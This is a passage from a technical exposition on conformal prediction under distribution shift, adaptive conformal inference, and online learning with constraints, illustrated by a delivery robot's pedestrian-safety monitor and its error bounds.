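When conditions change slowly, recent data are a better guide than old data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past case a fixed weight and use the weighted scores to set the threshold. They bound the lost coverage by comparing the actual sequence of cases with one in which the next case has swapped places with a past case. The loss is small if the two sequences have similar distributions for every past case with a large weight. For independent cases, the distance between the sequences is at most twice the total variation distance between the two swapped cases.

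Suppose the distribution of the monitor's scores shifts by a total variation distance of 0.0001 with each delivery. With 999 equally weighted scores, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points. Weighting each score 0.5 per cent less than the next more recent one reduces this limit to 3.8 points. Weighting each score 1 per cent less would reduce it to 2 points, but the old scores would then count for so little that the monitor could no longer support a 99 per cent target, and the disc would cover everything.

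Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity data from Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The engineer can choose the weights without knowing how fast the environment drifts, but she needs a limit on the drift to compute the remaining loss. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025), which optimises decisions against a range of possible distributions, also assumes a known limit on how far each past distribution lies from the next.

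*Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) applies the same idea to scenario programs that an engineer solves repeatedly. In a simulated path-planning problem with a moving obstacle, the weights grew in proportion to time, and V stayed below ε as often as intended. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulation with a regular back-and-forth movement, and the paper contains no proof for a changing environment.

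### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction keeps coverage at the target level for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. The engineer works out how far coverage could fall in deployment under the worst of these distributions, then enlarges the prediction set until coverage there meets the target.

A common measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken over cases from the deployment distribution. Suppose a set has coverage b under the calibration distribution. Under a deployment distribution with a KL divergence of at most ρ, its coverage z can't be so low that

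z ln(z/b) + (1−z) ln((1−z)/(1−b)) > ρ.

To find the coverage she needs on the calibration data, the engineer sets z to her target and solves for the largest b that satisfies the limit. The results for a target of 99 per cent are:

| KL divergence allowed | Coverage needed under the calibration distribution | Scores needed for a finite disc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.01 | 99.84% | 627 |
| 0.02 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |
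| 0.05 | 99.9975% | about 40,000 |

With the monitor's 999 scores and a KL divergence of 0.01, the disc's radius would be the largest score instead of the 990th smallest. At 0.02 the disc would be infinite, and the backup controller would have to take over whenever a pedestrian was present. Doubling the share of deliveries in heavy rain from 5 to 10 per cent is enough to produce a divergence of about 0.02, even if nothing else changes.

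The engineer may set the divergence limit for whole deliveries or for scores. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the fact that computing a score can't increase the divergence, so a limit for whole trajectories also holds for the scores. A limit estimated directly from the scores may be much smaller, because many differences between deliveries don't affect the forecast error.

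### When the controller causes the change

The environment can also change because of the controller. In the scenario design with ten margins, the engineer replayed recorded deliveries with different margins. The recorded pedestrians walk as they did before, no matter how the robot moves, but real pedestrians might step around a cautious robot or cut in front of it. The engineer would then draw the wrong conclusion from the replay about which margins would have avoided a violation, even if the streets haven't changed.

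A new controller also takes the robot to places that the data didn't cover. With a larger margin it may drive closer to the kerb, where the forecasting model was trained on few pedestrians and makes larger errors. Those errors change how the robot moves, which changes what it encounters next. Small differences can add up over a delivery. If each of its 1,000 steps shifts the distribution of the next step by a total variation distance of 0.00005, the distance for the whole delivery can reach about 0.05.

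*Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) addresses this problem for a self-driving car. A learned model predicts where other vehicles will go, based on data in which they mostly don't react to the car. When the car merges or changes lanes, they may brake or make room, so their movements follow a different distribution from the data.

Prashar's planner uses conformal prediction to detect vehicles whose behaviour deviates from the training data. For these vehicles, it estimates the KL divergence that the car's own movements cause and enlarges the prediction regions accordingly. A predictive controller then keeps the car out of these regions. Prashar chose a limit that varies with the car's state because a single limit could make planning infeasible.

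The size of the correction depends strongly on the target. Prashar reports simulation results for an allowed failure probability of 20 per cent. At that level, a KL divergence of 0.05 raises the required coverage under the calibration distribution from 80 to 90.5 per cent, which a modest data set can support. For the delivery robot's 99 per cent target, the same divergence requires about 40,000 scores. Prashar reports better safety with less caution in simulated traffic, but calls his method an approximate solution. The method has no data on other drivers' reactions in advance, so it estimates them while driving. If the drivers react more strongly than the estimate allows for, the guarantee no longer holds.

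A holdout test avoids part of the problem if the finished robot makes its test deliveries on real streets, because the data then include pedestrians' reactions to it. The bound applies to the environment as changed by this controller, until people get used to the robot and behave differently.

### Why no step can be safe under arbitrary change

When nothing limits the change, the monitor uses everything it has observed so far to draw a set of positions at each step. An adversary who knows the method and the past then decides where the pedestrian goes.

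If the method is deterministic, the adversary can work out the set in advance. If the set omits a position the pedestrian could reach, the adversary sends her there, and the step is certain to be an error. The monitor can guarantee coverage at this step only by including every reachable position.

Random choices make a monitor harder to exploit, because the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the current draw. Let p(y) be the probability, given the past, that the set contains position y. The adversary picks the position with the lowest p(y), so to guarantee 99 per cent coverage, the monitor must make p(y) at least 0.99 for every reachable position. The average area of the set is the sum of p(y) over these positions, so it must be at least 99 per cent of the reachable area.

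A monitor could ignore its sensors and, at each step, draw a set covering the whole reachable area with a probability of 99 per cent, and otherwise draw no set. Each position y would then be in the set with probability p(y) = 0.99, which meets the guarantee. No other method that meets the guarantee has a smaller average area, so data cannot reduce that area, however much the monitor has collected. For the same reason, Gui and colleagues state that a guarantee for each time step requires some assumption about the data.

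A guarantee for every possible sequence has to include the worst one, whether or not an adversary chose it. Most pedestrians are not trying to trick the robot, but the engineer can exclude that sequence only by making an assumption about pedestrians.

Physical limits are one such assumption. Suppose a step lasts one second and nobody moves faster than 5 metres per second. Then a disc with a radius of 5 metres around the pedestrian's current position always contains her next position. Its area is about 79 square metres, compared with 2 for the 0.8-metre disc in the earlier example. The engineer can guarantee that this disc will contain her without any learning, but on a busy pavement it would leave the robot little room to move.

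The result sets a minimum on how often the backup controller must drive. At some steps, the pedestrian could reach a position less than half a metre from where the learned controller plans to go. The monitor's set must contain that position with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and the backup controller takes over whenever the set contains it. If 400 of the 1,000 steps in a delivery are like this, the backup controller must drive for at least 396 of them on average.

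A different monitor would not avoid this. Suppose the engineer drops prediction sets and requires only that the chance of a violation be at most 1 per cent at every step. The adversary can send the pedestrian into the robot's path at each of the 400 steps, so a violation occurs whenever the learned controller is driving. The learned controller may therefore drive at each step with a probability of at most 1 per cent. If the 1 per cent limit applies to the whole delivery, the backup controller must handle all 400 steps in at least 99 per cent of deliveries. This holds even if the backup controller never causes a violation.

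An engineer who assumes nothing about how the environment changes therefore can't make a useful promise about each step, but she can still limit how often errors occur over a long period. Although the adversary can cause an error whenever the set leaves out a possible outcome, it can't stop the monitor from enlarging later sets until the error rate comes back down. Online methods use these adjustments to control the average error rate over time.

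## How adaptive conformal inference controls the error rate

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the size of the monitor's disc after every step. Gibbs and Candès add one number to ordinary conformal prediction, a working level α_t that can differ from the target α. At each step, the monitor sets the disc's radius to the (1−α_t) quantile of past scores, so a low level gives a large disc. Once the robot has seen where the pedestrian went, the monitor updates the level:

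α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With α at 0.01 and γ at 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.00495, while a step without an error raises it by 0.00005. One error offsets the increases from 99 steps without errors, so the level has no long-run drift only if errors occur at one step in a hundred.

If the monitor keeps 1,000 past scores and the level is 0.01, the radius is the 990th smallest score. After an error, the radius rises to the 995th smallest, and it then takes about 20 successes to move down one rank.

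If the level falls below 0, the disc covers everything and the backup controller stops the robot. If it rises above 1, the monitor draws no disc, so the learned controller drives as if no one were there, and the step counts as an error wherever the pedestrian goes.

### An exact count of the errors

If the level starts between 0 and 1, it always stays between −γ and 1+γ. One step lowers it by at most γ(1−α), which is less than γ, so it could fall below −γ only from a value that was already negative. But at a negative level the disc covers everything, so no error can occur and the level rises. Similarly, an error is certain when the level is above 1, so the level falls, and a single step from below 1 can't raise it past 1+γ.

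Let E be the number of errors in the first T steps. The update adds γα to the level at every step and subtracts γ at every error, so

α_(T+1) = α_1 + γαT − γE.

Solving for E gives

E = αT + (α_1 − α_(T+1))/γ.

This is an equality. The first term is the target number of errors, and the second is the deviation from it. When γ is 0.005, each 0.005 rise in the level corresponds to one error fewer than the target.

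Since the level stays within its range, the deviation can't grow with T. Gibbs and Candès insert the extreme values and divide by T to get their published bound:

|E/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 0.01, the right-hand side is 199/T. After one delivery of 1,000 steps, the bound is about 20 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. After 1,000 deliveries, the error rate must be within 0.02 percentage points of 1 per cent.

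### What the proof needs

The proof uses only the update rule, the fact that each step either is or isn't an error, and the two extreme cases. None of these involves a probability, so the bound holds even in the setting of *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025), where an opponent picks the data.

The equation for E also holds however bad the forecasting model is. It would hold even if the monitor chose its radius at random whenever the level was between 0 and 1.

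The extreme cases, however, are essential. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) reverses them, presumably by accident, giving an empty set for levels below 0 and a full set for levels above 1. A monitor that followed this version would draw no disc once its level became negative, so it would make an error, lower the level further, and make another error at every step after that.

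The full set must also always contain the true outcome. Suppose the engineer limits the disc to a radius of 5 metres, and a cyclist covers 8 metres in one step. Errors can then occur even when the level is negative, so nothing stops the level from falling. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) studies a method with this weakness. The method's widest set extends only as far as the largest calibration score, so the paper needs an extra assumption about how often that set misses the true outcome.

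The same paper considers the case where the algorithm observes only some outcomes. For the robot, this happens when a pedestrian disappears behind a van. If the monitor updates its level only when she is visible, the equation counts only the errors at those steps. The data don't include the other errors, so the engineer needs a further assumption to say anything about them.

### Errors within a shorter window

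The equation also holds if the count begins later. For m steps starting at step s, the number of errors is αm + (α_s − α_(s+m))/γ. Two levels can differ by at most 1+2γ, so every window of m steps contains at most

αm + (1+2γ)/γ

errors. With γ at 0.005, the second term is 202. The table compares this limit with independent errors that each have a probability of 1 per cent. The last column gives a number of errors that they would exceed with a chance of less than one in a million.

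| Length of window | Target number of errors | Most that ACI allows | Practical limit for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 8 |
| 1,000 steps (one delivery) | 10 | 212 | 28 |
| 20,000 steps | 200 | 402 | about 270 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 10,000 | 10,202 | about 10,480 |

ACI keeps the total number of errors over a million steps closer to its target than it would be if errors occurred independently at random, but it allows an error rate of 21 per cent over a single delivery.

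### A burst of 203 errors

Suppose the level starts at 0.01 and the forecasts keep improving, so that each score is lower than all earlier ones. The pedestrian is then always inside the disc, and the level rises by 0.00005 per step. It reaches 1 after 19,800 steps, or almost 20 deliveries, when the disc has shrunk to almost nothing.

The environment then changes so that the pedestrian ends up outside the disc at every step. Each error lowers the level by only 0.00495, so 203 consecutive errors can occur before the level falls below 0 and the disc covers everything. If each step lasts one second, the monitor is wrong for more than three minutes without a break. The error rate over all 20,003 steps is still 1.01 per cent.

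If errors were independent with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that 203 given steps would all be errors would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁶. Even a run of five errors anywhere in 20,000 steps would have a chance of only about two in a million. An engineer who saw only the average error rate could not distinguish independent errors from a long run of errors, during which the learned controller drives for minutes with a monitor that is always wrong.

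This example is a worst case, since it requires thousands of steps of steady improvement followed by a complete reversal. A milder version can occur without an adversary. Suppose the engineer collected the past scores on busy streets and never updates them. The robot then works in a quiet district. There, a disc whose radius is the median of the old scores contains the pedestrian 99 per cent of the time, so the level settles near 0.5.

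When the robot returns to the busy streets, the chance of an error at the first step is 50 per cent. Gibbs and Candès give a formula for how the error rate changes on average after a poor starting level. Here it gives about 64 errors in the first 200 steps, compared with a target of 2.

Updating the scores would help a lot. In the quiet district, the disc would shrink because the scores became smaller, while the level stayed near 0.01. The disc would still be too small when the robot returned, but three errors in quick succession would push the level below 0 and stop the robot. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* also warns against a fixed set of reference scores, because the best level can then vary widely as conditions change.

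### How ACI behaves on real data

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of how much stock prices would move from day to day. They set the target error rate at 10 per cent and measured the error rate over periods of 500 trading days. The window bound would have allowed 252 errors per period, about half the days. The measured rate always stayed within the range expected of independent errors.

For comparison, Gibbs and Candès also tested a version that kept the level fixed at 0.1. Its error rate was sometimes far from the target, for example on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison from a group of 12 because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI performed well on all 12.

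In their second test, they predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election. They arranged the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive on election night. The fixed version's coverage dropped sharply when the count moved into a new time zone, while ACI's coverage stayed close to its 90 per cent target.

ACI's results depended heavily on the choice of score. In the main stock market test, Gibbs and Candès divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, ACI's error rate swung much further from the target, because the raw errors grew and shrank with the market's volatility. For the robot, the engineer could divide the distance between the predicted and actual positions by the model's estimate of its error in that situation. Crowded crossings and empty pavements would then produce more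 similar scores.

These tests are encouraging about ordinary changes in the environment. They provide less evidence about the robot, because children who have learned how to stop it react to it, whereas neither the stock market nor the voters reacted to the prediction sets.

### Choosing the step size

The excess in the window bound is roughly 1/γ, so a larger step size γ shortens the possible bursts of errors, but it also makes the disc react more strongly to each error. The table shows these effects for a target error rate of 1 per cent.

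| | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors allowed beyond the target share in any window | 1,002 | 202 | 22 |
| Longest possible run of errors | 1,011 | 203 | 21 |
| Consecutive errors that take the level from 0.01 to below 0 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

With γ at 0.05, a single error at a level of 0.01 pushes the level below 0, which makes the disc cover everything. The level takes 79 steps to return to 0, and the robot would stand still throughout, even if the error had been a harmless accident.

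Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 with a target of 10 per cent. At that target, it takes 23 consecutive errors to bring the level from 0.1 to below 0, and the disc then covers everything for at most 9 steps. With the same step size and a target of 1 per cent, three consecutive errors bring the level from 0.01 to below 0, and the disc can then cover everything for up to 99 steps. An engineer who copies their step size for a stricter target therefore gets a monitor that is much more sensitive to errors.

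The disc keeps changing even in a stationary environment. If the scores are i.i.d. and the monitor's estimates of their quantiles are accurate, the standard deviation of the level is about √(γα(1−α)/2). For the robot, this is half a percentage point, so the chance of an error often lies between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Gui and colleagues find the same dependence on the square root of the step size γ in a version of ACI that adjusts the radius directly.

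In that version, each error widens the disc by η(1−α) and each success narrows it by ηα, where η is a step size in metres. If no score can exceed B metres, the total number of errors differs from the target by at most (B+η)/η. With B at 5 metres and η at 5 centimetres, the difference is at most 101 errors. The step size is easier to interpret in this form, but the engineer must know the largest possible score.

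How large γ should be depends on how fast the environment changes. Gibbs and Candès analyse a random environment in which the best level, the one that would make the chance of an error exactly α, moves by an average distance Δ per step. If the past scores give accurate quantiles, the mean squared difference between the actual chance of an error and the target is at most about

Δ/γ + γ/2.

The first term is large when the level follows the environment too slowly, and the second when the level swings too much. Their sum is smallest at γ = √(2Δ), so a step size of 0.005 is best if Δ is 0.0000125, which adds up to 0.0125 over a delivery. The bound is then about 0.005, which means the chance of an error could typically differ from the target by up to seven percentage points. The bound is therefore of little use for a 1 per cent target. In practice, the engineer also doesn't know Δ.

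Jun and Ohn describe ACI as highly sensitive to γ for the same two reasons, slow adaptation and oscillation. Oscillation is easy to miss because it can leave the average error rate unchanged. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* discusses an objection by Bastani and colleagues that ACI may reach its target error rate without ever finding the right level. If the disc is too large for a while and then too small, the two mistakes cancel in the average.

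That paper's remedy is to run eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and give more weight to the copies that have performed well recently. Another option is to reduce the step size over time, which makes the disc's size fluctuate less but weakens control of the long-run error rate.

### Meeting the target with useless sets

As in the earlier example, a monitor can meet the target without any data by repeating a cycle of 99 full sets and one empty set. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a cycle as an experimental baseline and calls the resulting sets "practically useless". *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar example to argue that researchers should also measure regret, an algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

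ACI itself can fall into this cycle. Suppose an adversary moves the pedestrian outside the disc whenever the disc doesn't cover everything. Once the level falls below 0, it takes up to 99 steps to climb back, and the next disc then produces another error. The monitor eventually makes one error in every hundred steps and stops the robot at the other 99. Any monitor that met the target against this adversary would have to stop the robot just as often, because any disc that doesn't cover everything leads to an error. However, a robot with excellent forecasts that hardly ever has to stop could have the same error rate.

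Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a stricter measure for independent data whose distribution may change. They average the absolute difference at each step between the target and the chance of coverage given the past, so positive and negative differences can't cancel. In the cycle of 99 full sets and one empty set, coverage is 1 percentage point too high at 99 steps and 99 points too low at the other. The average absolute difference is 1.98 points, although the long-run error rate is exactly on target.

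Liang and colleagues prove that a small average difference ensures a long-run rate close to the target, but that the reverse isn't true. But their measure doesn't directly test whether the sets are useful. A monitor that always covers everything has an average difference of only 1 point, so it scores better than the cycle, even though the robot never moves while a pedestrian is present.

### Forced errors and a limit on one side

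Because ACI shrinks the disc until errors return, even perfect forecasts eventually lead to errors. If the level started at 0.01, it would pass 1 after about 19,800 steps. The monitor would then draw no disc and make an error. If no other errors occurred, this would repeat every hundred steps.

Gui and colleagues' algorithm makes such errors deliberately. When one more success would take the total number of errors too far below the target, it outputs an empty set "to force a miscoverage". This makes sense for a statistician who wants prediction sets no larger than necessary, but it means the robot ignores a pedestrian to bring its average error rate back up toward the target.

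A safety engineer needs only the upper limit, and the equation for E provides one. The number of errors is highest when the final level is as low as possible, so

E ≤ αT + (α_1 + γ)/γ.

If the level starts at 0.5, the robot can make at most 101 more errors than the target rate allows. If it starts at 0.01, the robot can make at most 3 more. The published bound for a starting level of 0.01 is 199 because it covers deviations both above and below the target. If the engineer starts the level at −γ, the disc covers everything for the first 100 steps, and the error rate since the start never exceeds 1 per cent.

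This limit applies to errors counted from the first step, so it doesn't prevent a burst of errors later. In the example with 203 consecutive errors, the level also started at 0.01. The robot had made no errors for 19,800 steps, so the limit allowed all the errors permitted over those steps to occur in a row.

To prevent this, the engineer can stop the level from rising above a ceiling c. Whenever the ceiling cuts off a rise, the level ends up lower than the update rule would have put it. The equation for the errors in a window then becomes an upper limit, and no window of m steps can contain more than

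αm + (c + γ)/γ

errors. With c at 0.01, the second term is 3. The burst after 19,800 steps without an error would then end after three errors instead of 203, and a delivery could contain at most 13 errors instead of 212.

The ceiling removes the lower limit on the error rate, so the rate may stay well below 1 per cent. The disc's radius never falls below the 99th percentile of the past scores, so the backup controller may take over more often than the target requires. If the monitor keeps its scores up to date, the disc can still shrink as the forecasts improve.

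## What online learning adds: regret, constraint totals and shorter windows

ACI controls how many errors the monitor makes, but not how far outside the disc the pedestrian is, how large the disc is or how much the caution hinders the robot. Online learning expresses such quantities as a loss and measures an algorithm by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

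### ACI as gradient descent

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* uses the *pinball loss* to derive the version of ACI that adjusts the radius itself. For a disc of radius q and a score S, the loss is

(1−α)(S − q) if the pedestrian is outside the disc, and α(q − S) if she is inside.

With α at 0.01, a disc that is 10 centimetres too small costs as much as one that is 9.9 metres too large.

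The fixed radius with the lowest total loss is the 99th percentile of the scores. A small increase in the disc's radius lowers the loss by 0.99 per unit of radius at each step with an error, and raises it by 0.01 per unit at every other step. The two effects balance when one step in a hundred is an error.

Gradient descent changes the radius by the step size η times the slope of the latest loss, in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope is −0.99 after an error and 0.01 after a success, so the disc widens by 0.99η or narrows by 0.01η, exactly as in ACI.

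The standard analysis of gradient descent limits the regret to roughly D²/η + ηT, where D is the largest possible score. The best step size is about D/√T, which gives a regret of about D√T, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. A large step size, however, makes the number of errors easier to control. For a million steps and a D of 5 metres, the best step size for the regret is 5 millimetres, and the number of errors could differ from its target by up to 1,001. With a step size of 5 centimetres, it could differ by up to 101.

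### Low regret without coverage

Low regret doesn't ensure the right error rate. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives a short counterexample with a 50 per cent target. The counterexample also works for the robot's 1 per cent target.

Suppose the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1 metre, and the monitor's disc is always 2 millimetres too small. The monitor's loss at each step is then 0.99 × 2, or 1.98 millimetres. The best fixed radius is 1 metre. Its loss is zero when the score is 1 metre and 5 millimetres when the score is 0.5 metres, so its average loss is 2.5 millimetres. The monitor therefore has negative regret, although it makes an error at every step.

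The monitor does so well because its radius follows the alternating scores, which no fixed radius can do. The example also depends on how the pinball loss treats small misses. A pedestrian 2 millimetres outside the disc adds almost nothing to the loss but counts as a full error. For a robot that keeps half a metre away from people, such errors may matter less than a few 3-metre misses by a monitor with perfect long-run coverage.

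The right error rate doesn't ensure low regret either. If the score is always 0.5 metres and a full disc has a radius of 5 metres, the cycle of 99 full discs and one empty one has an average loss of about 5 centimetres per step. A fixed radius of 0.5 metres would have no loss, so the regret grows in proportion to time.

Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret does imply the right coverage if the scores are i.i.d. and the monitor sets its radius without using information about the current situation. The monitor then can't predict the next score, so any radius other than the 99th percentile has a higher expected loss. The proof also assumes that the scores are spread out enough that a radius close to the percentile has nearly the right coverage. If the regret grows like √T, their bound on the coverage error shrinks like 1/T^(1/4). ACI's bound shrinks like 1/T and needs no assumption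 about the scores.

This link no longer holds when the monitor uses information about the situation, even with i.i.d. data. Suppose each step happens at random either at a crossing, where the score is 1 metre, or on a quiet pavement, where it is 0.5 metres. A monitor that recognises the place can make every disc 2 millimetres too small, as before.

A stricter measure, *swap regret*, avoids this problem. It groups the steps by the radius the monitor used and compares each group with the best fixed radius for that group. In the example, 50 centimetres would have been better at all the steps with a radius of 49.8, so the swap regret is positive. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret implies *threshold-calibrated coverage*, meaning the error rate is close to the target among the steps that used each radius. They also prove the converse.

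For each radius, both results require the scores at the steps that use it to be spread fairly evenly. If the score were always 0.5 metres, a fixed disc of that radius would have no regret of any kind, but its error rate would be 0 instead of 1 per cent. The limit on the coverage error also includes half the largest share of scores allowed in a narrow range. More data don't reduce this term, so for a 1 per cent target, that share has to be well below 2 per cent. An adversary who sees the radius before choosing the score could easily violate the condition.

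### Constraints on a total

Regret can also measure what the robot gives up by being cautious. In *online convex optimisation*, an algorithm chooses a decision x_t from a convex set at each step, and only then learns the convex loss function f_t. The robot's decision could be a list of motor settings, and its loss could combine delay and energy use.

Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, add constraints of the form g(x) ≤ 0, which are fixed and known in advance. The usual way to satisfy them is *projection*, which moves the decision after each gradient step to the nearest one that satisfies all the constraints. Every decision then meets the constraints and regret stays at about √T, but finding the nearest decision can take a lot of computation. Mahdavi and colleagues skip this step and let single decisions break a constraint, but limit the total, g(x_1) + … + g(x_T).

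They prove that simply adding a fixed penalty for violations to the loss can fail, because for any fixed penalty there are losses and a constraint for which either the regret or the violations grow in proportion to T. Their algorithm instead raises the penalty's weight after a violation and lowers it after a decision well within the constraint, much as ACI changes the disc after errors and successes.

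| Version of the algorithm | Growth of the regret | Growth of the total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) |
| With a tightened constraint | T^(3/4) | Total is at most 0 |
| For linear constraints | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

For a million steps, T^(1/2) is 1,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, before constants. The second version replaces the constraint g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) ≤ −b/T^(1/4), for a constant b. Over T steps this lowers the constraint total by bT^(3/4), enough to cancel the basic version's violations, but the tighter constraint raises the regret. These rates date from 2011, and later algorithms have improved on them.

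### Signed and unsigned totals

The total in these bounds is *signed*, so a decision well within the constraint cancels a violation. An *unsigned* total adds up only the violations. Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from a pedestrian, and g is the shortfall from that distance:

| Step | Distance | Shortfall | Signed total | Unsigned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m | −0.4 m | −0.4 m | 0 m |
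| 2 | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 0 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 0.7 m | −0.2 m | −0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 4 | 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |

The robot came within 10 centimetres of someone, yet its signed total is zero, the same as for a robot that stayed exactly half a metre away throughout. Signed totals make sense for energy use or motor heat, where a quiet period makes up for a busy one, but they make little sense for collisions.

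ACI's guarantee also concerns a signed total, in which 99 harmless steps cancel an error, whatever its consequences.

If the constraint is fixed and known, projection keeps the unsigned total at zero. The problem is harder when the constraint changes and the algorithm learns it only after deciding. Suppose the robot sets one safety margin before each delivery and afterwards learns the smallest margin that would have avoided a violation, which is never more than 2 metres. If it starts with no margin and then always uses the largest of these required margins so far, its shortfalls can't add up to more than 2 metres, whatever the sequence. Its margin also never exceeds the smallest fixed margin that would have avoided every violation.

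Even this unsigned total doesn't limit the number of violations. If the requirement rises by 1 millimetre per delivery, the robot violates its constraint on 2,000 deliveries in a row. With i.i.d. deliveries, by contrast, the chance that delivery number n sets a new record is at most 1/n, so the robot averages fewer than eight violations in its first 1,000 deliveries. Another practical drawback of the rule is that one freak delivery raises the margin permanently.

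### What no algorithm can achieve against an adversary

Projection and adjustable penalties work in the setting of Mahdavi and colleagues partly because the adversary controls only the losses. They cite a 2009 result by Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu for the case where the adversary also affects the constraint. In that case, an algorithm that must satisfy the constraint only on average over time generally can't achieve the low regret possible without it.

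A small game illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the robot may make at most 500 units of noise in 1,000 steps, and each step of driving makes one unit. During the first 500 steps, driving earns 1 metre of progress per step, while waiting earns nothing and makes no noise. An adversary then chooses between two endings:

- The street closes, so the robot can earn nothing more and makes no more noise.
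- The street clears, so each step of driving earns 2 metres and still makes one unit of noise.

The benchmark is the fixed share of steps spent driving that, in hindsight, would have earned the most metres within the noise limit. If the street closes, that share is 100 per cent and earns 500 metres. If the street clears, it is 50 per cent and earns 250 + 500 = 750 metres.

The robot has to decide how much to drive before it knows whether the street will close or clear. If it drives for 375 of the first 500 steps and the street closes, it makes 375 metres of progress, 125 less than the benchmark. If the street clears, it has 125 units of noise left and makes 375 + 250 = 625 metres of progress, again 125 less. Driving more in the first 500 steps would increase the shortfall if the street clears, and driving less would increase it if the street closes. Random choices don't help, because the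 expected progress depends only on the expected number of steps spent driving. In a version with a million steps, the shortfall would be 125,000 metres, so the regret grows in proportion to time.

The problem disappears if the benchmark must keep expected noise to at most half a unit at every step. It can then drive at most half the time in either ending, and a robot that also drives half the time matches it. An engineer who wants both low regret and safety can therefore do better by comparing the robot with designs that satisfy the constraint at every step, even though they are a weaker benchmark.

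### Satisfying a constraint at every step

A controller's decisions also affect the situations it faces later. *Nonstochastic control* applies online learning to this problem and lets an adversary choose the disturbances. It can satisfy a constraint at every step if the engineer knows how the system responds to its controls and how large the disturbances can be.

Suppose the robot has to stay within 1 metre of a line along the pavement. At each step it steers sideways by u_t, and bumps push it by w_t, which is at most 10 centimetres in either direction. Its position p_t relative to the line then follows

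p_(t+1) = p_t + u_t + w_t.

Because the engineer knows this equation, the robot can calculate each past push from its own movement. Let it steer back to the line and add a weighted sum of the last h pushes:

u_t = −p_t + m_1w_(t−1) + … + m_hw_(t−h).

The robot's next position is w_t + m_1w_(t−1) + … + m_hw_(t−h). In the worst case, all these terms point in the same direction, and the robot's distance from the line is 0.1 × (1 + |m_1| + … + |m_h|) metres. So the robot always stays within 1 metre of the line if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 9.

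This is a fixed, known and convex constraint on the weights. The robot can use gradient descent to learn weights that make its steering smoother, and project them back onto the allowed set after each update. The limit holds for every sequence of pushes of at most 10 centimetres, including one that an adversary chooses in response to the robot's movements.

In this example, the robot can cancel its whole position in one step. A heavier robot would need several steps, so its position would also depend on the weights it used earlier. The engineer would then need to leave an extra margin and change the weights slowly.

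The guarantee fails if either assumption is wrong. A kick that moves the robot by 40 centimetres could take it over the limit. If the steering equation can be wrong by another 10 centimetres per step, the engineer has to plan for disturbances of 20 centimetres, and the weights must add up to no more than 4. For pedestrians, the corresponding limit is how far a person can move in one step, which again gives the impractical 5-metre disc.

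### Guarantees over shorter windows

When an engineer can't limit the disturbances so tightly, she may still want an algorithm that performs well during each delivery, not just over a long period. Dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), the method from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* that runs eight copies of ACI, adapts an algorithm that Gradu and colleagues developed for control. After each step, DtACI spreads a small share of the copies' total weight evenly among them, so a copy that has performed badly for a long time can regain weight quickly when conditions change.

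DtACI's theorem limits the average excess loss over any window of m steps, but the engineer must choose m in advance in order to tune the algorithm. The paper uses 500. The loss here is the pinball loss of the level, which runs from 0 to 1, rather than of the radius. Part of the limit is

4(1 + γ_max)² √((P + 1)/m),

where γ_max is the largest step size among the copies and P is how far the best level moves in total during the window. The theorem requires γ_max to be slightly above 1, so this part is at least 16/√m. For a 1 per cent target, the loss per step can hardly exceed 0.99 anyway, so the theorem says nothing about windows shorter than about 260 steps, even if the environment doesn't change at all. It also doesn't cover the paper's own experiments, where the largest step size was 0.128.

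The limit is useful for a 1 per cent target only over much longer windows. In a stable environment with accurate quantiles, using a level of 0.02 instead of 0.01 doubles the error rate but raises the average loss by only 0.00005. For the limit to rule out such a doubling, the window would have to contain about 100 billion steps, with a smallest step size far below the paper's 0.001.

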